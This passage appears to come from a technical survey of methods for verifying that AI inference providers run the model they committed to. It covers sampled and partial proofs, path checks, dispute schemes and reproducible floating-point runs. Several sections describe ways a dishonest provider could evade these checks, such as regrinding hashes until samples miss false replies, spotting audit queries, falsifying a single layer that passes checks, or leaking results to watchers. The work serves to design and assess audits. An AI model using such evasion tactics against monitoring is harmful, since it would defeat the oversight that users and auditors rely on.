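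A fixed sampling rate suits neither very large nor very small services. At 0.1%, a service with 100 million queries a day would make 100,000 proofs a day, 33 times as many as it needs to detect cheating on 0.1% of replies. A service with 10,000 queries a day would make only ten. To make 299 a day, it would have to sample 3% of its traffic, which would add 150–284% to its serving cost. Spreading the 299 proofs over a month would add only 5–9.5%, but cheating could then continue for weeks before anyone noticed.

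For Sable, these percentages exclude the added cost of serving the slower integer model. At sampling rates below about 1%, that cost exceeds the cost of the proofs, so a provider that wants cheap audits has a strong reason to look for a method that works with its ordinary floating-point model.

### An audit that tolerates rounding

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, present such a method. It works as follows:

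1. The provider publishes a commitment to a full-precision version of its model.
2. It serves its ordinary model and records the scores behind each choice of token. It sends the user a commitment to these scores along with the reply.
3. An auditor poses as an ordinary user and asks for a proof only after receiving the reply.
4. The provider runs the full-precision model over the same token choices and proves how far its scores lie from the recorded ones. The auditor flags a reply if too many of its tokens show a large gap.

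In the prototype, the proof in the fourth step comes from a protected area of a CPU instead of from cryptography, so the auditor has to trust the chip's maker. A cryptographic proof would be hard to use in this step because floating-point arithmetic takes so much computation to prove. Producing the CPU's proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference on a GPU. Recording the scores reduces serving speed by at most 1%.

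The test often misses subtle cheating. When Guo and colleagues replaced a large model with a smaller one from the same family, it flagged 42–99% of the false replies, depending on the model and the questions. When they ran the right model at 8-bit precision instead of 16-bit, it flagged only 1.3–10.3%. If each false reply has a probability d of failing the test, the chance of at least one failure becomes 1 − (1 − fd)<sup>n</sup>. For a provider that cheats on 10% of queries, reaching 95% takes:

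| Chance that a false reply fails the test | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| 100% (exact proof) | 29 |
| 42% (smaller model, hardest case) | 70 |
| 1.3% (lower precision, hardest case) | 2,303 |
| 1% (planning assumption in *IMMACULATE*) | 2,995 |

Guo and colleagues therefore propose about 3,000 audits a day. They estimate that an honest reply fails less than once in 100,000 tests, and they allow three failures a day before rejecting a provider. Assuming that each audit of a provider that cheats on 10% of queries has a 0.1% chance of producing a failure, they calculate at least a 30% chance of catching that provider each day. The chance that it would escape for a whole month is about 0.002%.

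The scheme assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least a tenth of its queries. If a provider lowered the model's precision on only 1% of queries, the same rule would have less than a 1% chance of catching it in a month. Adding up the whole month's failures would work better, because this provider would have about nine and an honest one fewer than one.

For a service that handles more than 300 million queries a day, 3,000 audits cover less than 0.001% of the day's traffic. Even if each audit takes 900 times as long as inference, the audits add less than 1% to the service's total running time.

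Song also mentions proof-of-sampling schemes, in which checkers put down a deposit and hold a copy of the model. These schemes do not work for a provider that keeps its weights secret.

### Cheating on a few replies

If the verifier demands a proof for each reply with probability s, the chance of catching at least one of M false replies is 1 − (1 − s)<sup>M</sup>. The next table shows the sampling rate s needed to make this chance 95%.

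| False replies in total | Sampling rate needed | Added cost at a factor of 50 | Added cost at a factor of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.15% | 0.28% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 15% | 28% |
| 10 | 26% | 13 times | 25 times |
| 1 | 95% | 48 times | 90 times |

A provider has to falsify many thousands of replies to save money, so proving a very small random sample will expose the fraud. But an attacker needs only one false reply to slip a security hole into a program, and catching it requires proving nearly every reply.

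For the same reason, sampling cannot assure a user about one particular reply. Even if the provider falsifies fewer than 1% of replies across the service, it may have targeted this user or this question. The company with the $20,000 contract decision should buy a proof of that reply for 7 cents.

A random sample also leaves out very long requests, because neither Sable nor FlashProve can yet prove them. A provider could substitute a different model on every such request without risking a failed proof, and these are the requests where substitution saves it the most money.

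### When cheating stops paying

Suppose that each substitution saves the provider an amount g, and that the provider pays a penalty P when a proof fails. With a sampling rate of s, a substitution costs an average of sP, so cheating loses money if

s × P > g

Serving a 4,608-token request on a busy GPU costs about 0.1 cents, and a provider that substituted a much smaller model might save 0.08 cents of that. If 1 in 100,000 requests is sampled for proof, the penalty for getting caught has to exceed $80 to make the substitution unprofitable on average. At that rate, proofs add less than 0.1% to the serving cost.

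The condition also holds if the provider pays the penalty only once and then has to stop. A provider that cheats on every query falsifies 100,000 replies on average before one is sampled, and doing so also saves it $80.

Delay changes the result much more. If the service answers 100 million such queries a day and the proof arrives a day after the reply, the provider saves another $80,000 before anyone catches it, so the penalty must also cover that amount. For a large service, shortening the delay is therefore more useful than raising the sampling rate.

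A public scandal would probably cost a well-known company more than these sums in lost business. An anonymous reseller has less to lose, so a customer might ask it for a deposit.

Penalties work poorly when a single false reply is valuable. If someone at the provider could gain $20,000 by altering one answer, the penalty would have to be $2 billion at a sampling rate of 1 in 100,000, and $2 million even at a rate of 1%. An intruder who alters replies does not pay the provider's penalty.

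### What makes a sample fair

All these calculations assume that the provider can't influence which replies the verifier checks, or change them afterwards. In practice, that takes several safeguards.

The provider has to commit to its replies before anyone chooses the sample. When users choose from their own replies, the provider has already committed by sending them the text. When an outside auditor chooses from the provider's records, the provider has to commit separately, for example by putting each day's requests and replies into a Merkle tree and publishing the root hash before the auditor chooses.

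The provider could still leave false replies out of the tree. Preventing this would require the provider to sign each reply and some users to check that theirs are included. If the provider left out 1,000 replies and each had a 1% chance of being checked, the chance that nobody noticed would be about 1 in 23,000.

A provider could also lower the share of false replies in its records by adding millions of very short queries of its own and answering them honestly. Sampling replies in proportion to their length makes this more expensive, because the added records must then contain as many tokens as real traffic.

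The provider also has to keep its records until the sample is drawn. For an exact proof, it needs to keep little more than the texts, which take up about 1.8 terabytes a day for 100 million requests of 4,608 tokens each. The scores in *IMMACULATE* take up about a kilobyte per token, or at least 50 terabytes a day for the same number of requests if each reply has 512 tokens. Avoiding that storage is one reason for its auditor to ask for a proof immediately.

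The choice of sample must also be unpredictable. If it depends only on a hash of the published records, a provider can change a trivial entry and recompute the hash until the sample misses every false reply. If 1% of replies are false and 299 are sampled, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, so the provider needs about 20 attempts on average.

Song's design, which samples operations inside each computation, assumes a cheater may try up to 2<sup>64</sup> times and keeps the total chance of success below 2<sup>−40</sup>. Matching that margin here would take 7,173 proofs, which would cost $459 at Sable's price. The sample can stay at 299 proofs if it is chosen using an outside random number drawn after the provider has published its records.

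If auditors send their own queries, the provider may recognise them from their accounts or questions. If it recognises nine out of ten audit queries and answers those honestly, but cheats on 1% of the other queries, 299 proofs give only a 26% chance of detecting the cheating.

A refusal to provide a proof, or a proof that arrives after a fixed deadline, has to count as a failure. Otherwise, a provider asked for 299 proofs could deliver 296 valid ones and blame a technical fault for the missing three, which were for false replies. Solberg describes a related trick for replies that depend on chance, in which the provider refuses requests until the user's random number leads to a reply it likes. Users can guard against this by counting refusals for each prompt, or by sending the number only after the provider has committed to answering.

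This rule can punish honest providers. Song aims for an honest service to fail no more than once in about a million replies (2<sup>−20</sup>). At that rate, the service would fail about once in ten years with 299 proofs a day, but every ten or eleven days with 100,000. A verifier can allow one failure if it takes a larger sample. Detecting cheating on 1% of replies then takes 473 proofs instead of 299, raising the cost to about $30. For an open-weight model, the verifier can also rerun the query to check whether Sable's integer model really has no defined result for it.

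If the verifier uses exact proofs, every user has to be served the integer model, with its small loss of accuracy, even users who never ask for a proof.

### Who could choose the sample

Users are in the best position to protect themselves, because they can check just their own queries. Suppose a provider cheats on every query from one customer, which accounts for 0.01% of its traffic. Sampling the whole service would take 29,956 proofs, at a cost of about $1,900, for a 95% chance of detecting the cheating, while the customer could detect it with a proof of any one of its own queries.

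But a provider can learn which customers never ask for proofs and cheat only them. Software that requests proofs at random for all users by default would prevent this. A proof also costs the provider about 50 times what it might charge for the query, so a hostile user could run up large bills for the provider by demanding thousands of proofs. The provider could charge a fee for each proof and refund it if the proof fails.

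An independent auditor can spread the cost over all customers. At Sable's price, 3,000 proofs a day would cost about $70,000 a year. An organisation that had already tested the model for dangerous abilities would be a natural choice, because it knows which commitment belongs to the model it tested. But Sable's verifier needs the full prompt and reply, so an auditor who samples real traffic would read customers' private conversations, unless it sampled only customers who had agreed to this. The auditor could send its own queries instead, but these would be easier to recognise as audits.

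A regulator could require complete records and impose large penalties, which a private auditor usually can't do. To check that a data centre runs only approved models, the regulator would have to sample from its own record of everything that leaves the building, not the provider's record. It would also have to decide how many false messages it could tolerate. Sampling one message in a million would cost almost nothing, but on average about a million false messages would leave before the regulator found one.

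## Can a proof cover only part of each computation?

Instead of proving a few queries in full, a provider can prove a small part of every query. The partial proof is good at catching a provider that ran a different model throughout, but it will probably miss a change to a single layer. The designs below follow the same sequence:

1. The provider runs the model and records its intermediate values.
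2. It commits to all these values before it knows which ones anyone will check.
3. A random draw selects a few parts of the computation.
4. For those parts, the provider proves that the committed outputs follow from the committed inputs and weights, or simply reveals the numbers so that the verifier can recompute them.

The commitment in the second step prevents the numbers from being changed later but doesn't show that they are correct, and nobody checks the parts that aren't drawn.

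### Sampled layers of a 70-billion-parameter model

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) cuts an integer model into chunks of about half a layer each. Neighbouring chunks share one committed set of values, so the output of one chunk must be the input of the next. The provider always proves the first and last chunks, which tie the computation to the prompt and the reply, and must also prove others chosen by a random draw.

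Their largest test used Llama-2-70B, a Meta model with 80 layers, which they cut into 163 chunks. They ran it on a server with two terabytes of memory and no GPU, and limited the text to eight tokens.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Loading and converting the model, once | 8,906 s |
| Committing to the weights, once | 10,553 s |
| Running the integer model | 48,706 s |
| Committing to the intermediate values and proving five chunks | 1,259 s |
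| Verifying the proof | 46.3 s |

Running the model took 13.5 hours per inference, or 97.4% of the total time, mainly because of the engine, which ran on a single thread. On a GPU, Sable's engine reads thousands of tokens with an integer model about half as large in little more than a second. The proof took 21 minutes, but with only eight tokens, most of that work was on the weights, so this figure is a poor guide to how long it would take to prove an ordinary request.

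Two of the five proved chunks were the first and last, so the draw selected only three of the other 161. If one of those 161 is false, the chance of catching it is 3/161, or 1.9%. In general, if b of M chunks are false and the draw selects s, the chance of selecting at least one false chunk is

1 − C(M − b, s) / C(M, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from n. For Llama-2-70B this gives:

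| False chunks out of 161 | Chance of detection, 3 drawn | Chance of detection, 20 drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 12.4% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 23.4% |
| 8 | 14.3% | 66.3% |
| 80 | 87.5% | over 99.99% |
| 161 | 100% | 100% |

If a provider falsified one chunk in every reply, a verifier would need 160 independent audits for a 95% chance of catching it.

These chances also depend on who draws the chunks. In the tests, the provider's software derived the draw from a hash of the commitments, so a cheating provider could retry until the draw missed the false chunks, as with a sample of queries. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. With three draws from 161 chunks, the first attempt would nearly always succeed. Lim and Yong therefore call for an outside random number, released only after the provider has registered a single set of commitments for the request.

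### Part of every query, or all of some?

Lim and Yong measured how proving time changes with the number of chunks proved on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, split into 47 chunks. Proving all the chunks took 1,256 seconds. Proving the first, the last and five random ones took 277 seconds, or 22% as long. These times exclude running the model.

For the same proving time, a provider could instead prove 22% of its queries in full. The next table compares each approach's chance of catching a given false reply.

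| False chunks out of 45 | Five random chunks of every query | Full proofs of 22% of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 22% |
| 2 | 21% | 22% |
| 5 | 46% | 22% |
| 22 | 97% | 22% |
| 45 | 100% | 22% |

Partial proofs are worse than full proofs of random queries when only one chunk of the computation is false, and better when many are. They can therefore give a customer good evidence about each individual reply, which sampling queries can't, but only if the cheating affects much of the computation.

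Proving several requests together further reduces the proving time per request. A single proof covering twelve requests of up to 16 tokens took 182 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for one request. But the twelve requests share one random draw, so they count as only one audit.

The prototype is not ready for real use. It relies on test parameters that might allow whoever generated them to forge proofs, and it does not hide the weights. The integer version of TinyLlama also had the same top-ranked next token as the original at only about 85% of positions.

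### Why one false layer is hard to find

Random checks work well in full proofs because an error-correcting code spreads any change across much of the committed data. A model's layers have no such redundancy. An error in layer 40 changes the values in every later layer, but each later layer can still compute correctly from the wrong values it receives.

Suppose an attacker alters the output of one chunk and then runs the rest of the model normally. The reply may be completely different, but only the altered chunk was computed incorrectly. A verifier who checks any other chunk will find that its output follows correctly from its input.

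A provider that substitutes a cheaper model and commits to that model's intermediate values is much easier to catch. Those values are inconsistent with the committed weights in every layer, so checking almost any chunk will expose the substitution.

But a more careful cheat could adapt the trick that might fool TOPLOC so that only one chunk is false. It could write the reply with a cheap model, run the committed model over the finished text, and then alter only the values that enter the final chunk so that they lead to the cheap model's tokens. For the 4,608-token request, the extra pass takes about a third of the GPU time of proper serving, so the cheat could still save money. Lim and Yong acknowledge that a correct final chunk can rest on fabricated values, though they do not claim that one false chunk is enough to produce any false answer.

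Very small errors are a problem even if the verifier checks every layer, because most methods tolerate some rounding. Lim and Yong cite a construction by Or Zamir in which small deviations, each within its layer's tolerance, together change a network's result. Their own proofs allow a small range of values in the normalisation steps, and they have not shown that every value in that range leads to the same tokens.

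### Opening one path through the network

Anchuri and colleagues have the provider reveal the sampled numbers instead of proving the arithmetic. They treat the model as layers of neurons, where each neuron computes one value from values in the previous layer.

1. The provider commits to the value of every neuron with a Merkle tree. It has already published a commitment to the weights.
2. The verifier picks a random neuron in the output layer. The provider reveals its value, the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them, and the verifier recomputes the neuron.
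3. The verifier picks one of those inputs at random and checks it in the same way, then continues backwards until it reaches the prompt.

Checking isolated neurons worked less well because the differences between two models appeared mostly in the later layers. A path passes through every layer and links the reply to the prompt.

On Llama-2-7B with an RTX 3090, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took about 12. The same group's run of zkLLM took 388 seconds, about 67,000 times as long as the commitment. The 5.8 milliseconds exclude running the model and cover 64 rows of values per layer, presumably one per token. Still, the commitment takes negligible work compared with any full proof. The file is about 3.4 MB, roughly half of it weights and the data needed to check them. At 5 cents per gigabyte, sending it would cost about 0.02 cents, some 40 times the cost of 5.8 milliseconds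 of GPU time at $2.50 an hour.

The method needs so little computation because it replaces the usual cryptographic guarantee with a separability assumption. Two models that give substantially different outputs for the same prompt must also have different intermediate values, and the method assumes that these differ in enough places for a random path to find a mismatch. Suppose the values fail to separate with probability at most ε<sub>sep</sub>, and the path test misses well-separated values with probability at most ε<sub>tst</sub>. A substituted model then goes undetected with probability at most ε<sub>sep</sub> + ε<sub>tst</sub>. No theorem gives these two bounds for a real LLM, so they have to be estimated from experiments.

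Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which has similar weights. They fed both models' values through the same committed weights and measured how far the results differed. The average difference rose from about 0.013 in the first of the 32 layers to 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge values for the chat model by numerical optimisation. In about 3.5 million tested paths, the forged values never came closer to the true ones than 0.373 by the same measure.

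The experiments are indirect evidence because they measure the distance from the true values, which the verifier doesn't know. The verifier can check only whether each revealed value follows from the revealed values before it. An attacker who alters one layer and computes the rest honestly could therefore produce values that are far from the true ones but pass almost every check.

Anchuri and colleagues say that their formal argument covers only the case where a provider runs a different model and commits honestly to that model's values. Protection against arbitrary forgery remains an open problem for LLMs. If a dishonest provider falsifies a single neuron in a layer of 4,096, one random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of reaching it. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 12,300 paths, and the proof would grow to 42 GB if those paths shared no data.

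### Sampled operations in a commercial service

FlashProve-Next, Song's design for companies with secret weights and ordinary floating-point models, takes smaller samples from the computation. A typical sample is one matrix product, or one attention step, for one token. Operations that take more compute are more likely to be selected, and the proof hides which operations it covers. The proof also samples reply tokens and checks that each one follows from the committed model and its rule for random choices.

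The proof covers random draws from three separate pools: operations on the prompt, operations that generate the reply, and reply tokens. Keeping the pools separate prevents a long, honestly processed prompt from hiding a short reply generated by a cheaper model. If an outside source supplies the random seed, the proof needs 51 draws from each pool, or 153 in all. If the provider derives the seed from its own commitments, it can keep trying for a favorable one, so the proof needs 105 draws from each pool.

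The formal guarantee covers only cheating that affects at least half of a pool. Lowering that threshold to a tenth would take 2,073 draws instead of 315 and make the proof about 6.6 times as expensive. The draws should also catch a good deal of cheating below the threshold. With an outside seed, 51 draws have a 99.5% chance of finding a fault that affects 10% of a pool and a 40% chance of finding one that affects 1%. If an attacker changes one token in a 512-token reply and the model then continues normally, the chance of catching the change is about 10%. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

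Some cheats that save a lot of computation leave very few false operations. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, Song skipped every second layer and filled in zeros. Any matrix times zero is zero, so nearly all the skipped products passed the check, and the false operations made up only 0.011% of the model's computation. Song therefore also checks the steps that led to each sampled operation, up to three levels back. Under this rule, operations making up 98.7% of the computation counted as false. However, the first complete prover went back only one level, and no fixed depth is guaranteed to catch a more elaborate version of the trick.

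Song labels each result as measured or estimated. The complete proofs are all for small models:

| Model | Draws | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, first version | 315 | measured: 3,878 s, 150 MB |
| Qwen3-0.6B, newer version | 153 | measured: 570 s, including 450 s of proving; 8 MB |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | measured: 273 s, but with too few draws for a secure proof |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | part of a proof only | measured: 1.5 s; the weights are public and the result is not tied to the served reply |
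| Models with 70 and 400 billion parameters | – | estimated: the size of one part of the proof, with no proving time |

The first version took about 1,009 times as long as producing the reply, and the newer one about 103 times. Both factors are relative to serving a single request, and at least the first baseline was very slow, producing 126 reply tokens in 3.84 seconds, or 33 per second. On the same type of GPU, Song's test of vLLM produced 356 tokens per second for one request and about 8,500 for a batch of 32. At that batched rate, the first proof would have taken more than 200,000 times as long as the reply.

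Sampling has not yet made this design faster than a full proof. On a similar GPU, Sable proves an entire 4,096-token request to a model 50 times larger in about a fifth of the newer prover's time. Part of the difference comes from the newer prover hiding the weights and accepting floating-point arithmetic. Much of its work also seems to be fixed, since proving Qwen3-4B's output took 160 seconds with only six draws. The overhead might therefore be lower for larger models, but nobody has measured it.

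Recording the intermediate values also slows down serving. In tests on Qwen3-4B, throughput fell by 1% for a single short request and by 13% for eight long ones. To keep the cost of proofs at or below the cost of serving, Song suggests proving at most 1% of replies. This would sample queries as well as operations, so customers would no longer have evidence about every reply.

### Separate proofs for each layer

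*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) makes a separate zero-knowledge proof for each layer and links the proofs through commitments to the values passed between layers. Checking every proof verifies the whole computation. An auditor who checks only some gets an equally strong guarantee for those layers and none for the others.

The tests were very small compared with Qwen2.5-32B, which has a width of 5,120 values per token. On one CPU, a complete layer with a width of 128 took 94 seconds to prove, and tests of the attention part alone reached a width of 256. Wang projects that each layer of the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768, would take 68 seconds to prove on a GPU.

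Wang also suggests checking the layers where errors have the most effect. On GPT-2, half of the layers chosen this way covered 65% of the measured sensitivity, compared with 54% for a random half. But a provider that can predict the choice can cheat in the other layers. As Wang describes it, the shortcut skips only the checking of proofs, so the provider does no less work.

### The designs compared

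| Design | Largest test of a whole model | Time to make the proof | Change likely to go unnoticed | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and Yong | Llama-2-70B, 8 tokens | 1,259 s on CPUs | one false chunk: missed 98% of the time | no, proofs may reveal information about them |
| Anchuri and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 5.8 ms, mostly for the commitment | one false neuron in a layer of 4,096: missed over 99.9% of the time | no, each proof reveals some |
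| Song | Qwen3-0.6B, with enough draws for security | 450 s on a GPU | a fault in 1% of a pool: missed 60% of the time with an outside seed | yes, but the argument for the fastest version is incomplete |
| NanoZK | none; one layer of width 128 | 94 s for that layer on a CPU | any change in a layer that the auditor does not check | yes |

Only the path test takes little enough computation to run on every reply today. Because it reveals weights, it suits open-weight models. A customer with a suitable GPU can rerun such a model, so the test is more useful to a customer without one, who can check a path in milliseconds on an ordinary computer. For closed models, Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving the path in zero knowledge instead of revealing it. That should take much less work than proving the whole model, but they have not built it.

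## Is it enough to prove only disputed queries?

If the provider proves only disputed replies, the proofs cost almost nothing per query. Sable's proof of a 4,608-token request costs 7.2 cents, so if customers dispute one query in 10,000, proofs add 0.0007 cents to the average query. But somebody first has to notice that a reply is false. Rerunning every query to look for false replies costs about 140 times as much as proving the disputed ones, and outsiders can't do it if the weights are secret.

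### How a dispute works

These schemes are called optimistic because a reply counts as correct unless someone objects. Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML*, adapted the idea from blockchains to machine learning. Their scheme works as follows:

1. The provider puts down a deposit, runs the model and publishes the result.
2. A challenge period begins, during which watchers with deposits of their own can rerun the query and object.
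3. If nobody objects in time, the result stands.
4. If someone objects, the two sides search for the first step on which their runs disagree. A referee carries out that one step, and the side that got it wrong loses its deposit. A successful challenger receives a reward.

Suppose the computation has eight steps, and the two sides agree on the starting point but not on the result. Their hashes of the intermediate values after step 4 match, so the disagreement comes later. The hashes differ after step 6 but match after step 5, so the referee only has to run step 6. Each comparison halves the number of steps in dispute, so a dispute over a trillion steps takes only 40 rounds.

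The referee in opML is a program on a blockchain, where computing is so expensive that it can run only a single processor instruction. The two sides first search the model's large operations, which they can run on GPUs, for the one they dispute. They then search inside that operation, instruction by instruction.

A cryptographic proof can replace the search. The challenger can demand a proof without having run the model, and the provider loses its deposit if it can't deliver one in time.

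### What the published schemes cost

In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), the client gives the same job to at least two providers instead of waiting for a volunteer to object, and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee finds the first operation on which they differ and recomputes it, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The client gets the right result as long as one provider is honest, but if all of them return the same false result, the client accepts it.

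Hiring two providers at least doubles the cost. Verde also needs special routines that make different GPUs give identical results. These added 58% to the running time of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 98% to that of an 8-billion-parameter one, so two providers together would use about 3.2 to 4 times the normal computing time. These figures are relative to normal 32-bit arithmetic, so the overhead would be larger relative to the 8-bit or 16-bit models that providers usually serve.

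*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) accepts small rounding differences instead of requiring identical results. Its settings added 0.3% to the response time of Qwen3-8B. In a dispute, the challenger does 0.39 to 1.24 times the arithmetic of one pass through the model, on top of the rerun that revealed the problem.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) checks every reply, whether or not anyone disputes it. Several verifiers each run the prompt and reply through the model in a single pass, then vote on whether to accept the reply. Disputes arise only when a provider appeals a rejection to a larger group. The paper puts the overhead of verification at about 1% of inference, though its own timings, 33 milliseconds for verification and 1,278 for inference, give 2.6%.

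Those timings are for a single request. By the same measure, one pass over the 4,608-token request takes about 2.5% as long as serving that request alone with SGLang, but it uses 37% as much GPU time as serving the request in a full batch. Blockchain fees add about 0.4 cents per verification, four times the cost of serving that request on a busy GPU.

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adds trusted hardware. The provider runs the model in the protected mode of an H100, and the chip's signature lets the customer provisionally accept the reply within about half a second. Watchers can still challenge the reply later, and the provider must prove a random 1% of queries. In simulations, the design kept 99% of an ordinary service's throughput and added 7 cents per query.

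The 7 cents consists of blockchain fees, with 5 cents to publish the data and 2 cents to check the signature. Sable could prove the whole 4,608-token request for about the same money. The 99% also looks too high, because the paper assumes that protected mode slows the GPU by 15–20%. The paper's average delay of 0.8 seconds can't include the random proofs, because proving 1% of queries at 1,200 seconds each would add 12 seconds to the average.

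| Scheme | Reported overhead when nobody disputes | Who or what has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| opML | described as close to normal running, without the watchers' work | one watcher who checks every result |
| Verde | at least 2 times the cost; about 3.2–4 times with its special routines | one of the hired providers |
| TAO | 0.3% more response time, without the watchers' work | one watcher with similar hardware, and sometimes most of a small committee |
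| VeriLLM | 1–2.6% by elapsed time, plus 0.4 cents in fees | most of the registered verifiers |
| Optimistic TEE-Rollups | simulated: 1% less throughput, plus 7 cents in fees | the chip or, if someone breaks its protection, one watcher |

### The cost of watching

The average cost of a dispute scheme is

expected cost per query = dispute rate × cost of a proof + cost of watching

For the 4,608-token request and one dispute in 10,000 queries, the first term is 7.2 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0007 cents. A watcher who runs each finished text through Sable's integer model needs about 1.5 seconds of GPU time, which costs about 0.10 cents. The table gives the cost per query in cents for different amounts of watching.

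| Watching | Cost of watching | Cost of disputed proofs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One watcher reruns 1% of queries | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.002 |
| One watcher reruns every query | 0.10 | 0.0007 | 0.10 |
| Three watchers rerun every query | 0.31 | 0.0007 | 0.31 |

The proofs would cost more than one full-time watcher only if customers disputed more than about one query in 70.

Because any reply might be disputed, the provider also has to serve everyone the slower integer model. That adds 0.07 cents per request, about 100 times the cost of the disputed proofs. Even with that and one full-time watcher, the scheme costs about a fortieth as much as proving every query, but most of the money goes to re-execution.

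Watchers also need to read everyone's prompts and replies. Chan and colleagues' design encrypts prompts so that only the protected chip can read them, but its watchers would also have to read them to rerun the queries.

### Why watchers may stop watching

If a provider falsifies one reply in 10,000, a watcher has to rerun an average of 10,000 queries to find one, at a cost of about $10. If the reward is less than $10, watching loses money. Once the watchers give up, the provider can cheat safely, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma.

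Conway and colleagues work out the balance point. Let C be the cost of checking a result, R the reward for exposing a false one, and L the watcher's own loss if a false result stands. If the provider cheats with probability p, a watcher who checks gains pR − C on average, and one who doesn't check loses pL. The two are equal when

p = C / (R + L)

A self-interested watcher has no reason to check a provider that cheats less often than this. With C at 0.1 cents, R at $10 and L close to zero, the threshold is one in 10,000. Raising the reward to $1,000 lowers it to one in a million. Competition among watchers raises the threshold. If ten of them check every query and only the first to object receives the reward, each earns a tenth as much on average.

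The dilemma matters little for a provider that only wants to save money. If a service with 100 million queries a day falsified one reply in 10,000, it would send 10,000 false replies a day, and using a much smaller model for them would save about $8. But those replies could include one that was altered in a way worth thousands of dollars to an attacker.

One proposed remedy is to test the watchers. In opML's "attention challenge", the provider at first publishes only a hash of its result and its address. Each watcher hashes the result with its own address and must respond if that hash falls below a certain value. A watcher that hasn't computed the result can't tell whether it has to respond. Watching then pays if the chance of having to respond, multiplied by the fine for not responding, exceeds the cost of checking.

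Conway and colleagues give an example in which checking a result costs a watcher 0.1 cents, the chance of being tested is 0.1% and the fine for failing is $1. They put the extra cost at 0.2 cents per request. The expected fine only equals the cost of checking, so the fine would have to be slightly higher to make checking worthwhile. The 0.2 cents leaves out the 0.1 cents for the check itself, so one watcher would cost three times as much as the inference. A watcher who skipped the check could still pass the test by getting the result from another watcher. A dishonest provider could send its false result to all the watchers in advance, and those who relied on it would have no reason to object.

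VeriLLM pays verifiers for each check, whether or not they find anything wrong, so they still earn money when cheating is rare. Each verifier commits to the intermediate values it computed, and a random draw then selects some of those values for comparison with the provider's. A verifier who did no work can't produce matching values and loses its deposit. But a dishonest provider can still give verifiers the values privately, which is one reason the scheme needs an honest majority.

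Yao and colleagues use customers' fees to pay for random audits and also allow voluntary challenges. If the two together cover 5% of queries, the penalty has to be more than about 20 times what the provider saves by cheating. This scheme works even if nobody volunteers to challenge a reply, but like any random audit, it will probably miss an attacker who needs only one false reply.

Their analysis dismisses attackers who keep their changes within the permitted rounding differences, because such an attack would cost more than the fee for the query. That comparison leaves out anything the attacker might gain elsewhere from a false reply.

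### When a dispute needs a cryptographic proof

If the weights are public, a referee can settle a dispute by rerunning the query for about 0.1 cents, compared with 7.2 cents for a proof. A referee with very little computing power can use the step-by-step search instead. Even when the referee is a program on a blockchain, the search can be cheaper than checking a proof. Chan and colleagues estimate $2.50 for an average dispute and $45 for checking a proof on Ethereum.

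The search doesn't work if the weights are secret, because the challenger has to run the model and the referee has to see the weights used in the disputed step. A large matrix in Qwen2.5-32B contains 142 million weights, about 0.4% of the model, so customers could start disputes just to collect weights.

A provider could give the weights to a referee that both sides trust, such as an auditor, to rerun disputed queries cheaply. A cryptographic proof is needed only if the provider won't let any referee hold the weights. FlashProve can produce one in about a minute for 4.1 cents, but only for texts of up to 1,024 tokens.

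Suppose, in that case, that the customer pays the 4.1 cents if the reply is genuine and receives $10 if it is false. A dispute is then worthwhile if the customer thinks there is more than a 0.4% chance that the reply is false.

### Results that differ between machines

An honest provider can be punished in a dispute over an ordinary floating-point model, because two correct runs may give slightly different results. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds away each 0.4 in turn. But it computes 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. A GPU splits long sums among many parallel threads, and the order of the additions depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch.

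opML avoids the problem with whole-number arithmetic and with software that performs floating-point operations identically on every machine. Verde's routines fix the order of the additions, but so far only for 32-bit models on a single GPU.

It may be enough to record how the provider ran the model. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without modifying them. Repeated runs matched in every bit if five things stayed the same:

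- the type of GPU;
- the exact weights;
- the way the provider divides the model among GPUs;
- the software versions;
- the number of requests in the batch at each step.

The content of the other requests made no difference, except in some routines for compressed integer weights, where parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

Most of the five items rarely change, so the provider mainly has to record the batch size at each step. If a step mixes prefill and decode, the provider also has to record each request's phase and length.

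The referee doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary CPU and imitates the rounding of four Nvidia GPU types. In a test on an attention block of Qwen3-4B with 4,000 tokens, it matched all 71 million values compared. The program doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts, although repeated runs of several such models on real GPUs matched each other.

This method is practical for settling occasional disputes. Under Cankaya's assumptions, one server CPU would need at least 12 minutes to recheck a 6,000-token request to a model with 100 billion active parameters.

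It is less suitable for watching all traffic. Prefill and decode can round differently, so a watcher with a GPU who wants an exact match can't check the finished text in one prefill pass. The watcher has to repeat the decode steps at the original batch size, which costs about as much as serving the queries did.

Providers can also use routines whose results don't depend on batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for Thinking Machines Lab's set of these routines, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for those in its V4 models. Both losses are smaller than the 42% that a busy provider loses with Sable's integer engine.

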